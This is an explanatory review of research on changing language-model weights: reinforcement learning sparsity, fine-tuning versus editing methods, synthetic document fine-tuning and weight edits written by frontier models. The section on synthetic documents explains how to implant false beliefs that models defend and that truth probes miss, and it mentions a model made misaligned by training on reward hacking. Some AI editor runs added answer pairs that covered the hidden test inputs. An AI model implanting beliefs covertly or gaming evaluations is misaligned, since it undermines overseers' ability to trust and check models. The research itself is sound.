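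A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that a behaviour is located in the edited weights. The experiment also shows that location matters more when the method of change is cruder. The edit against lying is consistent with this, since rescaling random weights of similar size barely affected how often models lied. That edit can only turn existing weights up or down, so it has to target weights that already carry the relevant signal, whereas gradient descent can create a signal where there was none.

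### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning once seemed to change only a small, distinctive set of weights. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. They counted preference methods such as DPO as reinforcement learning, and any shift below 0.00001 as no change. Two runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance. When the team repeated the training but updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got almost the same model, with equal or better scores.

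The changed weights lay in nearly every layer and matrix, unlike the kind of location someone editing weights directly looks for, and the weight differences had almost full rank. Identifying the changed weights required doing the full training run first. The type of data seemed to affect how many weights changed more than the type of training did. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91% of weights unchanged, while DPO on text unlike the model's own output left only about 7% unchanged.

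Much of the effect comes from rounding. Developers usually run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. A weight of 0.02 has to move by roughly 0.02/256, or 0.00008, before its stored value changes. At a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, one step moves it by about 0.000003. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that about 99% of weights receive a gradient at each step, but about 99% show no change after rounding. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes a run in which only 0.54% of weights in the training software's 32-bit copy stayed the same after an update.

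The number of weights counted as changed therefore depends heavily on the threshold. *What Broke & Why* (2026) counted a weight as changed only if it moved by at least 1% of the spread of weights in its matrix. By that standard, reinforcement learning had changed none of the weights in a 14-billion-weight model.

Rounding doesn't explain everything. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the fixed threshold with one suited to bfloat16 and still found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, against at most 19% after supervised fine-tuning. Raising the learning rate closed most of the gap. But five runs on different data made visible changes in similar places, with an overlap of about 0.58 in one layer, compared with 0.43 expected by chance.

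Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to need changes in those places, however. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) picked 1% of a model's weights at random, froze the rest, and trained on mathematics or a sorting task. Nearly all of the 20 sets they tried matched or beat full training, although any two sets shared almost no weights. The models were small, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, and training collapsed more often than usual. Performance fell sharply when only about 0.01% of the weights were trained.

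A poor choice of weights can still hurt results. Training a random 1% of the weights worked better than training the same number in only the first or the last layer. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did markedly worse when they confined it to the weights that dominate each matrix's main directions. The choice of layer also matters when very few weights are trained. *Label-free steering* (2026) trained 3,584 weights in a single layer and repeated this for nine layers. Final accuracy was strongly correlated with how much of the gradient reached those weights (a rank correlation of 0.917).

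### Facts, habits and judgements

On this evidence, location has little effect on whether a well-optimised change can work, but much more on whether the change carries over to rewordings, what side effects it has, and how well a crude edit works. That holds for facts and for at least one habit, truthfulness. Facts are easier to edit by formula because the subject's name supplies the key, not because each fact is stored in one place. General rules are more spread out than facts. In GPT-J, a rule's formula and description trace to layers 2–4 and instances of it to layers 13–15, so *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes editing separate groups of layers for them.

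Professional judgement is harder still. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEdit and LoRA fine-tuning to try to make Llama 3.1 8B score business proposals as each of nine experts had, on criteria such as technical validity and innovativeness. AlphaEdit did better for five experts, by 0.5 to 4.9 percentage points. LoRA did better for the other four, once by 25.6 points. The original model matched that expert's scores 9.4% of the time, the model edited with AlphaEdit 20.3% and the model fine-tuned with LoRA 45.9%.

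Lin and colleagues conclude that editing suits small adjustments and that fine-tuning is necessary when an expert's judgement is far from the base model's. Their answer to whether such judgement is localised and stable enough to edit is "often no, or only partially so". Their results only partly support the claim about distance. LoRA performed best for the two experts whom the original model matched least, but also for the two it matched most. For another expert, editing raised the match from 14.3% to 38.6%, which is not a small adjustment.

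The study also can't separate the effect of location from other difficulties, because AlphaEdit and LoRA differ in much more than which weights they change. One difficulty was specifying what the model should learn. Adding an expert's stated criteria to the material for the edit lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts. Editing produced a gain of 26.4 points on technical validity, which a reader can mostly judge from the proposal, but only 1.2 points on competitive advantage, which requires outside knowledge. The experts' judgments were also an unstable target, since they gave the same score only 37.5% of the time when they rescored some proposals three months later.

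## Which method makes a model hold a new fact?

Until 2025, most model-editing researchers regarded fine-tuning as a poor way to change a fact. They thought it overfitted to the wording of the new fact and made the model forget others. Yang and colleagues point out that this belief was a reason researchers developed specialised editing methods. *BetaEdit* (2026), which presents an editor that protects chosen keys much as AlphaEdit does, still lists fine-tuning among the methods that fail after several thousand edits.

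Much of the evidence for the belief came from two benchmarks. ZsRE consists of short questions from an older dataset, which researchers paired with false answers so that no model could already have learned them. CounterFact has 21,919 false statements like the one in the Pierre Curie example.

### One fact at a time or all the facts together

Yang and colleagues read the code behind the earlier tests and found that it trained the model on one fact until the model had memorised it, then moved on to the next and never went back. They call this order depth-first. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains in batches over repeated epochs, is breadth-first.

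A small example shows why the order matters. Suppose one row of a weight matrix starts at (0, 0). Fact A requires an output of 1 for the key (1, 0), and fact B requires an output of −1 for the key (0.6, 0.8). The smallest change that teaches fact A makes the row (1, 0), and the smallest further change that teaches fact B makes it (0.04, −1.28). Depth-first training stops after this first pass, with fact B correct but the output for fact A down from 1 to 0.04. A second pass over both facts leaves the output for A at 0.65, and a third leaves it at 0.88. Further passes approach the row (1, −2), which fits both facts exactly.

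Yang and colleagues saw the same pattern in Llama 3 8B. They divided 1,000 ZsRE facts into five groups and trained the model on one group after another. At the end, the model answered 96% of the last group correctly but only 51% of the first. With five passes over all the facts, it answered at least 97% of every group correctly.

They then compared the two orders for four fine-tuning methods, using one fact per step and the same other settings. On the 1,000 ZsRE facts, the success rate of FT-M, which trains MLP weights on the whole answer, rose from 75.3% to 99.7%. AdaLoRA, a form of LoRA that gives more rank to the matrices that matter most, rose from 3.8% to 90.5%. Success on rewordings rose from 67.2% to 91.8% for FT-M and from 3.3% to 69.7% for AdaLoRA.

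The other two methods, FT-L and RoseLoRA, stayed at or below 1% in either order. FT-L trains only on the last token of the answer, and RoseLoRA lets very few weights change. So training order doesn't explain every bad result in the earlier literature, and some of the baselines had other faults.

Going over the facts repeatedly also did little to protect the rest of the model. Llama's average score on five general tasks fell from 57.3% to 39.3% after breadth-first training with FT-M. Larger batches prevented much of this drop. A gradient computed from a single fact can point in an erratic direction, and averaging over several facts makes the steps steadier. However, larger batches also somewhat reduced success on rewordings.

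### Against the best editors

For the main comparison, Yang and colleagues combined epochs and mini-batches with training restricted to the small part of the network that their location sweep had favoured. They ran this method against six others on three models, with 3,000 facts from each of three datasets. Besides ZsRE and CounterFact, they used WikiBigEdit, which contains real facts from Wikipedia. Each model had to write its answer freely. These are the results for Llama 3 8B on ZsRE, without the two weakest methods:

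| Method | Success | Rewordings | General ability | Seconds per edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | – | – | 57.3% | – |
| MEMIT | 26.2% | 23.3% | 25.7% | 9.90 |
| UltraEdit | 34.9% | 22.7% | 55.9% | 0.22 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5% | 40.6% | 54.7% | 12.31 |
| RLEdit | 66.7% | 59.4% | 57.4% | 0.58 |
| Localised fine-tuning | 99.0% | 75.8% | 57.0% | 0.27 |

UltraEdit computes its changes with lightweight linear algebra, and RLEdit uses an auxiliary network trained with reinforcement learning to produce edits. Fine-tuning had the highest success rate in all nine combinations of model and dataset, beating the runner-up by an average of 33.7 percentage points. The editing methods were also less consistent. AlphaEdit succeeded on 94.3% of the CounterFact edits to Llama but only 6.7% of those to Mistral 7B.

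Fine-tuning did best on rewordings in six of the nine combinations. Its weak results came mostly from CounterFact, where the test puts irrelevant text in front of the original prompt instead of rewording it. MEMIT and AlphaEdit have an advantage on this test because they build each edit from several prompts with random openings. When Yang and colleagues added random openings to the fine-tuning prompts too, fine-tuning's score on the test rose from 33.2% to 50.9% on Llama, higher than both editors, and from 11.8% to 44.9% on Qwen2.5 7B.

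The team then increased the number of ZsRE facts in stages from 3,000 to 100,000. They tested only fine-tuning, RLEdit and UltraEdit, the three methods that had best preserved general ability. At 100,000 facts, the fine-tuned models still answered nearly all the trained questions correctly, but they did worse on rewordings than they had with fewer facts. With the other two methods, general ability fell sharply after 20,000 edits. Finally, the team trained Qwen2.5-72B on 100,000 facts. It correctly answered 99.8% of the trained questions but only 57.6% of the rewordings, so its near-perfect recall overstates how well it knew the facts. Its general ability fell from 64.8% to 62.5%.

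Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, reran the comparison with 3,000 facts. They confirmed the main result, with localised fine-tuning succeeding on 99.8% of the CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B. The ranking of the editors was less stable. AlphaEdit scored 80.3% on CounterFact and 83.4% on ZsRE, compared with 94.3% and 64.5% in Yang and colleagues' tests. The two teams scored answers differently, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

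Yang and colleagues measured general ability instead of locality, arguing that it is the stricter check. In their rerun, Jeong and colleagues measured both. After fine-tuning on CounterFact, Llama kept its original predictions on only 1.9% of the comparison prompts, against 15.8% after AlphaEdit. Fine-tuning also lowered its general ability from 62.1% to 41.9%, although Yang and colleagues had seen almost no loss. On ZsRE, fine-tuning did better than AlphaEdit on locality (51.2% to 36.1%) and caused no loss of general ability. The evidence that fine-tuning implants answers reliably is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it leaves the model's other predictions and general ability intact.

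### Ordinary questions and free answers

Success rates for the editors depend heavily on how researchers score them. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) combined three widely used question sets into QAEdit, a benchmark of 19,249 items such as "To whom was Grete Stern married?" (Horacio Coppola). They edited models to correct answers the models had got wrong, making each edit separately to the original model. The average success rate was about 96% by the usual scoring, but about 39% when the models had to answer as they would for a user.

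Four differences in procedure separate these figures:

1. The usual test repeats the exact prompt from the edit. The realistic test adds instructions before the question.
2. The usual test uses teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct answer as it goes. The model sees "Horacio" before it has to predict "Coppola", so an early mistake can't affect the rest of the answer.
3. The usual test cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer. In the realistic test, the model writes until it stops by itself.
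4. The usual test gives credit for each matching token. In the realistic test, a language model judges whether the whole answer is right.

The second and third differences inflated the scores most. On Llama 3 8B, with instructions in the prompt, ROME's score fell from 93.0% to 85.1% when the model had to write the answer without teacher forcing. When a model judged the answers, letting them run on lowered ROME's score from 78.3% to 55.6% and FT-M's from 75.1% to 52.8%. Many answers began correctly and then went wrong. One edited model kept repeating Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen's name, and another wrote that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd".

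In these realistic tests, the better method depended on the number of corrections. For single corrections on QAEdit, ROME beat FT-M on Llama 3 8B, 69.1% to 56.0%. On Llama 2 and Mistral, the two methods scored within three points of each other. But after 1,000 corrections in a row, ROME scored 0.1% on all three models, while FT-M scored between 22.9% and 53.1%, even with depth-first training.

The reversal by Yang and colleagues can apply only when a developer has many facts to implant. A single fact has no order, so breadth-first training can't improve on depth-first training there. With many facts, it seems to help a great deal. The later study adopted the realistic scoring and, for every method, added an end-of-text marker to the training answers so that models would learn to stop. With 1,000 QAEdit facts, breadth-first training then reached 96.3% on a different model, Qwen1.5-MoE, but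 that model wrote the right answer to only 40.7% of the reworded questions.

### Synthetic document fine-tuning

A model can answer a question correctly and still ignore the fact in the rest of its work. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), the method that one team used to teach a model a constitution's rules, tries to avoid this by imitating how a model learns facts in the first place, from many texts that take them for granted. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to implant false facts, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F and not 350°F. Their procedure has four steps:

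1. They write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true. It includes background, supporting reasons and likely consequences.
2. A language model proposes types of document, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, then ideas for each type. It writes the documents, criticises them and revises them.
3. The team puts a tag at the start of each document and leaves the tag out of the loss. They mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the model tends to bring up the implanted fact in answer to unrelated questions.
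4. They train the model with LoRA on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages. As in pre-training, the model learns to predict every token of the text.

The long description in the first step settles questions that a single sentence leaves open. For example, if gravity followed an inverse cube law, the length of the year might change, or some mechanism might keep it the same. Documents that agree on such points give the model a consistent account to learn. Variety also matters, since training on paraphrases of the description generalised less well than training on many kinds of document.

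### Does the model use the fact and defend it?

Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with prompting and AlphaEdit on Llama 3.3 70B, implanting 24 false facts one at a time. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact, and the team kept the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they broke the long description into single-sentence claims and edited each one into the model.

The facts fell into four groups, ordered from least to most implausible. The first group contained false claims about events after the model's training data ended, and the second contained false claims about events before then. The third contained subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The fourth contained glaring errors, such as the inverse cube law.

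The first tests checked whether the model used the fact when the request didn't mention it. The team asked for code for a smart oven, for safety procedures in a bakery kitchen, and for a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one. Models that had learned the fact through SDF or a prompt usually acted on it, except when it was egregiously false. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of the fact or one of its consequences, but not a coherent whole.

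The second set of tests put the model under pressure to reject the false fact. In one test, a system prompt warned the model that its recent training contained something false and told it to rely on common sense. In another, the model had to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact. In a third, a second model argued against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the fact. SDF models mostly kept to it, and some cited details from the synthetic documents to try to persuade the opposing model. Telling a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, to think for longer made almost no difference. In one case, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F is the common advice, but its answer was still 450°F.

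For a third set, the team trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to separate true statements from false ones, then applied it to the implanted facts. After SDF or prompting, it usually labelled the false fact true and the real one false. For a harder test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and trained classifiers to tell the two apart. These caught most of the false facts, but they missed all the ones about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events.

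Egregious facts were the hardest to implant. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The high scores for recent events somewhat overstate SDF's effect, because many of these claims were already plausible to the unedited model.

Slocum and colleagues describe the successful cases as genuine belief, meaning that the implanted fact behaves much like one learned in pre-training. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues more cautiously that a model trained with SDF may still be playing a role or may hold the fact only in some contexts. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) adapted many of the same tests to a belief about reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a scoring system. In that case, SDF did not prevent the model from becoming broadly misaligned when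 it was later trained on examples of reward hacking.

The comparison with AlphaEdit is also somewhat uneven. AlphaEdit changes links between a subject and an object, and splitting a connected account into such links removes much of what makes it coherent. SDF could spell out the consequences across 40,000 documents. The result is good evidence that a developer who needs a model to reason with a fact should train it on varied documents. It is weaker evidence about whether gradient descent is better than a formula when both start from the same sentence. It is not evidence for the localised fine-tuning of Yang and colleagues, which trains on a single question and answer per fact and was not included in these tests.

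### Do the consequences change too?

If Lyon became the capital of France, the Eiffel Tower would no longer be in the capital. *KnowledgeSmith* automatically generates questions about such consequences. It arranges facts in a hierarchy from broad concepts to specific details, changes one, and tests the model in several ways. A reverse question goes from France to its capital instead of from the capital to France. A multi-hop question requires the new fact as one step in a chain. Other questions check for contradictions, such as Paris being the capital of Germany in one answer and of France in the next.

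Each of these questions has four possible answers, so random guessing would score 25%. With ten examples, AlphaEdit brought Llama 3 8B to 25% accuracy and LoRA fine-tuning brought it to 16.7%. With 1,000 examples, LoRA dropped as low as 12.5%. Editing scored higher than training, but the results are better read as a failure of both methods, because they are not evidence that AlphaEdit made the model reason with the new facts. They also don't contradict the results for SDF, because *KnowledgeSmith* did not use documents written to spell out a fact's consequences.

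Even with richer data, an implanted view may not spread evenly. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. Their answers shifted less on questions further from the training topics, although the training still affected their results on a separate gender bias task.

### What the editors can still claim

Supporters of editing can reply that order matters for their methods as well. In the QAEdit study, MEMIT worked best when it computed all its edits in one batch, and much worse when it received them in small groups. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* derives an update that adds facts one by one but ends with the same weights as a single batch. The method keeps a running record of all earlier keys and computes each new target relative to the original weights. After 10,000 separate CounterFact edits to Qwen3-8B,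 this version of MEMIT succeeded on 91.3% of the edited prompts and 49.0% of the rewordings. On ZsRE, the figures were 90.9% and 84.5%.

Part of fine-tuning's lead may therefore have come from training on all the facts together. However, these scores only require the new answer to have the highest probability, which is easier than writing it out freely and stopping in the right place. The proof of equivalence covers only edits to one layer, or to several layers with independent targets, so it doesn't apply to the original MEMIT, whose layer edits depend on one another.

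Supporters of editing can also object that fine-tuning succeeds by allowing more side effects. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* addresses this by constraining fine-tuning until it affected unrelated facts about as much as editing did. On CounterFact, the constrained training still learned nearly every edited prompt, but it generalized to other wordings much less well than editing did. This is the best recent evidence for editing when side effects are matched, though it comes from a diffusion model, LLaDA, and may not apply to ordinary language models.

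Needing little data is an advantage of editing over SDF but not over fine-tuning in general, since Yang and colleagues fine-tuned on one question and answer per fact. SDF can also use fewer documents per fact. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trains a model on 200 to 500 documents for each of many facts, with the relevant fact stated in the prompt, to teach the model to believe facts it finds there. This worked better than prompting alone, but the model abandoned facts more easily under repeated objections than models trained by ordinary SDF on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

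Breadth-first training is slower per fact when facts arrive one at a time. The 0.27 seconds per edit in the table is an average over 3,000 facts that the model learned together. If the developer wants to add a new fact at once, training has to run again on the whole collection, which would take about 13 minutes for 3,000 facts at that rate. A more efficient training library cut the average to 0.04 seconds, or about two minutes for the whole set. Yang and colleagues suggest collecting new facts into small batches when a delay is acceptable.

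When a single correction is too urgent to wait, there is a good case for ROME, which takes only seconds and did better than fine-tuning on single corrections to Llama 3 8B. A developer could use it to fix one harmful error immediately and add the corrected fact to the next training run. Relying on ROME for every later correction would be a mistake, because it scored 0.1% after a thousand corrections.

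## Can an edit written by a language model match gradient training?

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit each apply a formula that researchers derived in advance for one kind of change. In weight-space programming, a language model works out which weights to change and by how much. On 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, had written the edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B mentioned earlier. They predicted that language models would soon take over the work of optimisers such as Adam, a standard form of gradient descent. But they had not compared Astra's edit with gradient training of the same small number of weights, which other researchers did within weeks.

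### Astra's repair of a looping model

When Qwen3.5-0.8B writes out its reasoning before answering, it often repeats the same few lines until it runs out of tokens. On MATH-500, 93% of its attempts hit a limit of 32,768 tokens, and it scored 7.9%. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra the model's weights and thousands of practice problems, and asked it to improve the model's mathematics without using gradients.

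Astra wrote Python programs for this task, whereas in some of the other experiments it was given only raw weights (Honnibal, 2026, *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*). The search took about eight hours and 28 runs of the model, according to *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026).

When the model loops, its residual stream shifts in a consistent direction. Let the vector u, of length 1, stand for that direction. Astra picked 64 columns of the second MLP matrix in layer 15 and 64 more in layer 19. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, compared the published weights with the originals and found that the change to each set of columns W follows one formula:

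W′ = W − 6uuᵀW

The term uuᵀW is the part of each column of W that lies along u. Subtracting it once removes that part, as ProFS does with toxic directions. Subtracting it six times multiplies that part by 1 − 6 = −5. In two dimensions, with u = (0, 1), the column (3, 2) becomes (3, −10). Each column is the value vector of one MLP unit, so a unit that pushed the model towards looping now pushes it five times as hard away from looping. A column has 1,024 entries, so the edit changes 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights.

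Syed found that the selected units write 40% to 56% more along u in looping answers than in answers that finish, so the reversed push is also stronger when the model loops.

After the edit, the model scored 48.1% on MATH-500, and only 33.1% of its answers hit the token limit. Its score rose from 13.8% to 67.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 21.0% to 62.3% on IFEval. Astra's edits to Gemma 3 270M, a smaller model that rarely loops, barely changed its mathematics score. Takehi and colleagues concluded that editing could remove an obstacle to an ability the model already had but could not give it a new ability.

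Barry argues that most of Astra's search amounted to solving a linear program by trial and error. A linear program is the problem of finding the best set of numbers under linear constraints, and ordinary software can solve it exactly. Barry stopped the loops with two solutions that took about a minute each, and they changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's edit. This shows that software can choose the numbers once someone has framed the problem, but Barry already had Astra's edit to work from, so it doesn't show that software would have framed the problem.

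### The same repair by gradient descent

Syed supplied the gradient baseline. To make the training data, Syed had the model answer 7,498 training problems several times each with reasoning switched off, kept 7,111 finished and correct answers, and rewrote each one as a stretch of reasoning that ends, followed by its result. To choose which weights to train, Syed ran the frozen model on part of this data, added up each weight's absolute gradients, and took the weights with the largest totals. Training them took two to nine minutes on one GPU.

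In these tests the model had only 4,096 tokens per problem. The unedited model finished its reasoning on one or two of the 500 problems and scored 15.4%.

| Weights trained | Chosen by gradient | Chosen at random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 140 | 39.0% | – |
| 1,398 | 42.9% | 16.3% |
| 139,750 | 45.5% | 43.4% |

Training 140 weights, about a thousandth of the number Astra changed, recovered most of the gain. With 1,398 weights, training worked only when the positions were well chosen. With 139,750, slightly more than in Astra's edit, random positions did almost as well as chosen ones. The most quoted feature of Astra's result, that it changed only 0.016% of the weights, is therefore less impressive than it sounds, because that is more than enough for this repair. Training also needed little data, as 50 examples were enough to reach 39.6% with 1,398 weights.

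The gradient selected an odd set of weights. In the 1,398-weight edit, 888 were in four columns in the first three layers, and each of those columns multiplies a coordinate that hardly varies from token to token. One such coordinate has a mean of −2.688 and a standard deviation of 0.067, so adding a vector d to its column adds about −2.688d to the residual stream at every token. Qwen3.5's linear layers have no bias terms, and changing these columns is an easy way for training to create one.

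Syed checked this explanation on an edit confined to the four columns. On 96 problems, the edited model scored 42.7%, and the unedited model scored 45.8% with three fixed vectors added while it ran. Gradient descent had in effect stored a steering vector in the weights, which fits the argument that the two methods can do the same job. This doesn't fully explain the 1,398-weight edit, because on their own, the 510 weights outside the four columns worked better than the 888 inside them.

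### Short and long token budgets

Astra's edit did badly under the 4,096-token limit, so Syed repeated the comparison under Takehi and colleagues' conditions, which allowed up to 32,768 tokens and penalized repetition. Only finished, correct answers count here. Syed's run of Astra's edit still scored a little higher than the published 48.1%.

| Edit | Correct | Hit the limit | Mean tokens per answer |
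| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Astra's | 52.1% | 32.0% | 21,966 |
| Gradient, 1,398 weights | 45.7% | 11.5% | 6,861 |
| Gradient, 139,750 weights | 45.6% | 16.2% | 7,501 |
| Same, at half strength | 46.7% | 42.9% | 16,230 |
| Astra's and 139,750 weights | 49.7% | 0.5% | 4,382 |
| Same, with the gradient edit at half strength | 62.2% | 8.2% | 11,523 |

With a large token budget, Astra's edit scored five to seven points higher than each gradient edit alone, but the gradient edits scored higher at every budget up to 16,000 tokens. Counting only answers finished within 4,096 tokens, Astra's edit scored 6.7% and the 1,398-weight edit scored 39.5%.

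With Astra's edit, the model finished its reasoning on 67.8% of attempts and was right on 76.8% of those. With the 1,398-weight edit, it finished more often, on 87.6% of attempts, but was right on only 52.2% of those. Combining the edits at half strength raised the share finished to 91.8%, with 67.8% of those right, for an overall accuracy of 62.2%. Syed chose half strength after testing three strengths on MATH-500 itself, so 62.2% is the best of three results, but quarter strength also gave 59.8%.

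Syed's baseline probably understates how well gradient descent could do when the model is allowed long answers. The training answers came from the model with reasoning switched off and had at most 1,536 tokens, so the training favored short answers. Training on long correct solutions, which Syed did not try, might have produced a model that thinks for longer before it stops. For this one repair, a few minutes of training match the frontier model's edit when answers must be short, but it is still unclear which method is better when they can be long.

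### Six tasks from sixteen examples

Skianis and Likas compared the methods on antonyms, French translation, naming capitals, forming past tenses, doubling a number and adding seven to it. Given only a bare query, Qwen2.5-0.5B usually copied the input and averaged 0.3%. With sixteen worked examples in the prompt, it averaged 89.3%. Skianis and Likas tested whether an editor could put the effect of those examples into the weights, so that the bare query would be enough.

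The editor received the 16 examples, the exact format of the test and a Python session. It could run the model at most 50 times, on up to 64 texts each time, and the software rejected any code that computed gradients. The gradient methods trained on the same 16 examples. Skianis and Likas gave these methods one advantage by tuning their settings on 30 more items that the editor did not receive.

The editors scored slightly higher on average than the four gradient methods, not counting runs in which the editor ran out of turns. None of the differences is statistically clear after correction for the number of comparisons. The editors also had more information about the tasks than the training methods did.

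| Method | Runs finished | Finished runs | All runs | Sixteen examples only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 16 of 18 | 88.5% | 89.7% | 79.5% (one data split) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14 of 18 | 90.4% | 80.5% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 16 of 18 | 93.0% | 87.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 18 of 18 | 92.6% | 92.6% | 81.0% |
| Gradient methods | All | 86.5–88.2% | 86.5–88.2% | 86.5–88.2% |

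When each unfinished run is scored as the editor left it, Opus 5.5 falls below every gradient method. Fable 5.1's score rises slightly because its two unfinished runs had left accurate edits in place. Gemini 4 Argon needed 150 turns, while the others had 80. With 80 turns, it finished one run in six.

The last column matters more for judging which method is better. A frontier model can name the capital of Peru without any examples, and in about half of the runs the editor wrote extra pairs of its own into its code. These covered up to 98% of the hidden test inputs. When Skianis and Likas forbade this, the editors fell behind, though Gemini stayed within 2.5 points of each gradient method. When they instead gave the editors' extra pairs to the gradient methods, leaving out any that appeared in the data splits, the gradient methods' scores rose to between 88.2% and 90.7%, and the editors' advantage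 disappeared.

Knowing the task is still useful when nobody has labelled any data. Gemini received 16 inputs without answers and one sentence that named the task. Its 14 finished runs averaged 94% on unseen items, or 83% with the four unfinished runs included. Ordinary fine-tuning needs answers, although a developer could have a frontier model write them and then train on them.

### What the editors wrote, and why new wording broke it

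Most editors reached for the same construction. Of 138 runs that Skianis and Likas had a model annotate, 89 mainly injected a task vector, which here means the shift that the sixteen examples cause in the residual stream at the end of the prompt. (This is not the task vector of Ilharco and colleagues.) In its smallest form the edit rewrites one MLP unit. A unit with keys g and h and value w adds

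silu(g·x) (h·x) w

to the residual stream, where silu(z) = zσ(z) is a smooth switch. The editor finds a vector k that detects the end of the test prompt, sets both keys to αk for some large α, and sets the value to v/(α silu(α)), where v is the task vector. If k·x = 1, the factors cancel and the unit adds exactly v. If k·x is small, it adds about (k·x)²v, so a match of 0.1 adds roughly a hundredth of v. Ordinary text is then almost unaffected.

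A script that built such units without a language model averaged 59%. It did nearly as well as the editors on antonyms and capitals, but scored about zero on arithmetic. The editors did better than the script because they tried a different approach when a construction failed. In one past-tense run, Fable 5.1 found a wording that the unedited model already answered correctly, then edited the weights so that the model treated the test format as that wording.

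The edits' main weakness also comes from their construction. The key detects the prompt's format, so changing the format can stop the edit from working. When Skianis and Likas rephrased the queries as questions and answers, accuracy fell to 13% with Fable 5.1's edits, compared with 48% with a rank-one update found by gradient descent and 89% with examples in the prompt.

In another condition, they showed Astra four wordings and told it that they would average its score over them. Its average over those wordings rose from 32% to 78%, while its score on the original wording fell from 93% to 84%. On five other wordings, these broader edits scored 20.9%, about the same as fine-tuned models (17.1% to 29.8%) and far below prompting with examples (79.9%). Neither written edits nor fine-tuning generalised well from sixteen examples in one format, though the problem was worse in Fable 5.1's edits.

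The edits' best result against training was on Qwen2.5-7B. The six edits that Gemini finished averaged 89.7%, compared with 73.0% for LoRA and 79.0% for a rank-one update on the same examples. Three spelling tasks account for nearly all of the gap between the edits and LoRA. On one of them, word length, the edit scored 100% and LoRA scored 52.8%. On the other three tasks, LoRA trailed by less than two points on average. Each figure comes from a single data split, and the comparison omits full fine-tuning because it needed too much memory for the 7B model.

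The edits were also no longer small. One changed 7.06 billion weights, nearly the whole model. On the 14-billion-weight version, Gemini's word-length edit scored only 16.2%, and an edit for naming a word's last letter scored 99.3% but raised perplexity from 4.8 to over 10,000.

### Networks written from nothing

Takehi and colleagues also had Astra write whole networks, starting with every weight at zero. Maier (2026) warns in *Weight-Space Programming* that the team's eight experiments differ in strength. Some rest on thousands of trials, and others on three or four right answers to toy problems. The team released complete logs, which made checking easier.

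*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-day effort at the Alan Turing Institute to repeat and extend the work. In the original experiment, Astra wrote 20,486 weights in one reply, without tools, for a network that plays a miniature version of the video game Breakout. The network scored 517. Goworek and colleagues repeated the experiment three times and got scores of 514, 550 and 307. They also invented two variants of the game, with the board mirrored or upside down, and Astra's networks for those averaged 515, so Astra was not copying a network from its training data.

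The comparison with training is less impressive than it sounds. Takehi and colleagues trained the same kind of network for 500 million steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and it scored 25. Goworek and colleagues think this baseline was poorly tuned and cite a tuned PPO network that scored about 679, though possibly under different conditions.

Astra's Breakout network works like a compiled computer program. It has only 815 nonzero weights. Some units track the ball's direction, others predict the column where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Opus 5.5 to translate the network back into Python without running it, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Models released in July 2026 could already write a good Breakout strategy in Python, and one of Opus 5's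 programs scored 580. Their networks for the game scored around 31 or less, so the new skill is turning the program into weights.

Recognizing handwritten digits can't be reduced to a short program and compiled into weights. Given the same rules and no images, Astra wrote digit classifiers that averaged 49.6% accuracy over three attempts, while training the same architecture on 60,000 images gave 96.7%. A simpler method, which compares each image with the average picture of each digit, scored 82.0%. Guessing would score about 10%, so Astra turned a general idea of what digits look like into working weights. But there seems to be little reason to use this approach when images are available for training.

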